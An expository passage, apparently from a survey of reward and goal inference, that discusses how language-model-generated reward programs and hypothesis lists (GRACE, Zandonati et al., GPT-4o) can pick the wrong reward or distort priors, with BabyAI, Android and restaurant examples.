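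Sapora and colleagues built three new BabyAI levels so that the language model could not have seen their rewards in public code. Two were uninformative because agents almost always failed even with the true reward. In the third, the agent had to open the door that matched the colour of a key. Agents succeeded 35% of the time when trained on GRACE's reward and 79% when trained on the true reward. This fits the worry about unfamiliar goals, but the evidence comes from only one level.

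A defender can reply that the language model can revise its first suggestions. GRACE shows the model where its programs fail, and in one BabyAI run this led it to correct a wrong colour code and add a missing object type. In the park example, a language model given the result that no grass weight predicts the twenty walks better than a coin toss could look for something that differed between the days.

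This works only if the record includes the dog. A program can combine recorded facts in ways no designer would by hand, but it can't use facts that nobody recorded. Zandonati and colleagues reduce the problem by letting their programs query a vision model about new properties, such as whether an object is fluffy. The designer no longer has to list the features in advance, but they still have to be visible in the camera images.

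GPT-4o's list for Alice also included a catch-all hypothesis, that her favourite food was "something completely unexpected". This reserves some probability for explanations missing from the list, which applying Bayes' rule to a fixed list does not do by itself. But the catch-all makes no clear prediction about what she will eat, so her choices provide little evidence for or against it. Its final probability was 0.057, close to the 0.05 it would have had if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely.

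#### A high score for the wrong reward

Even if the right candidate is on the list, selecting by fitness may pick another. GRACE separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on every BabyAI level, including the matching-door level, where its reward worked much worse than the true reward. On a level where the agent had to swap two balls between rooms, GRACE sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. On another, its reward often ignored the order in which the agent had to open two doors. An agent acting at random seldom opens both doors, so it provides few examples of the wrong order.

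Sapora and colleagues say that such errors are easily fixed by adding a relevant negative example, or by treating everything the learner does as negative. They used the second method in MuJoCo but not in BabyAI. This remedy depends on the trained agent making a mistake that reveals the error. If the learner's policy happens to open the doors in the right order, the flaw will remain in the reward until the agent works in a different environment.

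The language model's general knowledge can also make up for a weak test. In the Android tasks, the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. A program could therefore have passed by checking that the clock app was open, unless the language model had used its option to mark some of the expert's own screens as negative. The timer program went further and compared the digits on the screen with the time the user had asked for, but the fitness formula does not guarantee that a program will be this strict.

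Scoring by likelihood is a stricter test, because a program must make the demonstration more probable than the alternatives the demonstrator had. Zandonati and colleagues show how much this can help, but their planner must compute many plans and movements for each program, which requires much of the computation that GRACE avoids.

#### A list without a clear prior

When a designer builds a grid, the rewards on it and their starting probabilities are clear. With a list from a language model they may not be, because the list can repeat an idea in different words. For example, two of the hypotheses about Alice were that she loved comfort food and that she preferred simple, home-cooked meals. If every hypothesis starts with the same probability, an idea that appears twice gets twice the weight. The instructions for the restaurant task asked GPT-4o for hypotheses that were as mutually exclusive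 as possible, but this is difficult to achieve in plain English.

The block-word algorithm could correct for repeated suggestions because a simple table gave the probability of each one. It is much harder to calculate the probability that a language model will express a given goal in any wording. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives approximate probabilities within a finite pool of programs and doesn't formally correct for how the programs got into the pool. GRACE returns only the best program, so it doesn't compute a posterior.

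Enough evidence can outweigh a poor prior, but it does not help with candidates that predict the same behaviour. Merging duplicates is a more practical remedy. Programs are easier to merge than sentences because a computer can run two of them on many scenes and check whether they return the same goals. As with merging reward functions, this is safe only if the scenes include the kinds of place where the robot will later act.

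#### Newer models

Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since surpassed, so GPT-4o's failures don't establish limits of language models in general. In the goal-recognition test, GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o when given the whole plan.

The choice of model mattered less in the systems that used other programs for part of the work. GRACE did about equally well with GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and in the kitchen Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the top guess by less than four percentage points over the much smaller Phi-4-mini. A stronger model may propose a reward involving the dog sooner, but a formula that only compares the walker's states with those of a random walker could still rank a reward for walking on pavement higher.
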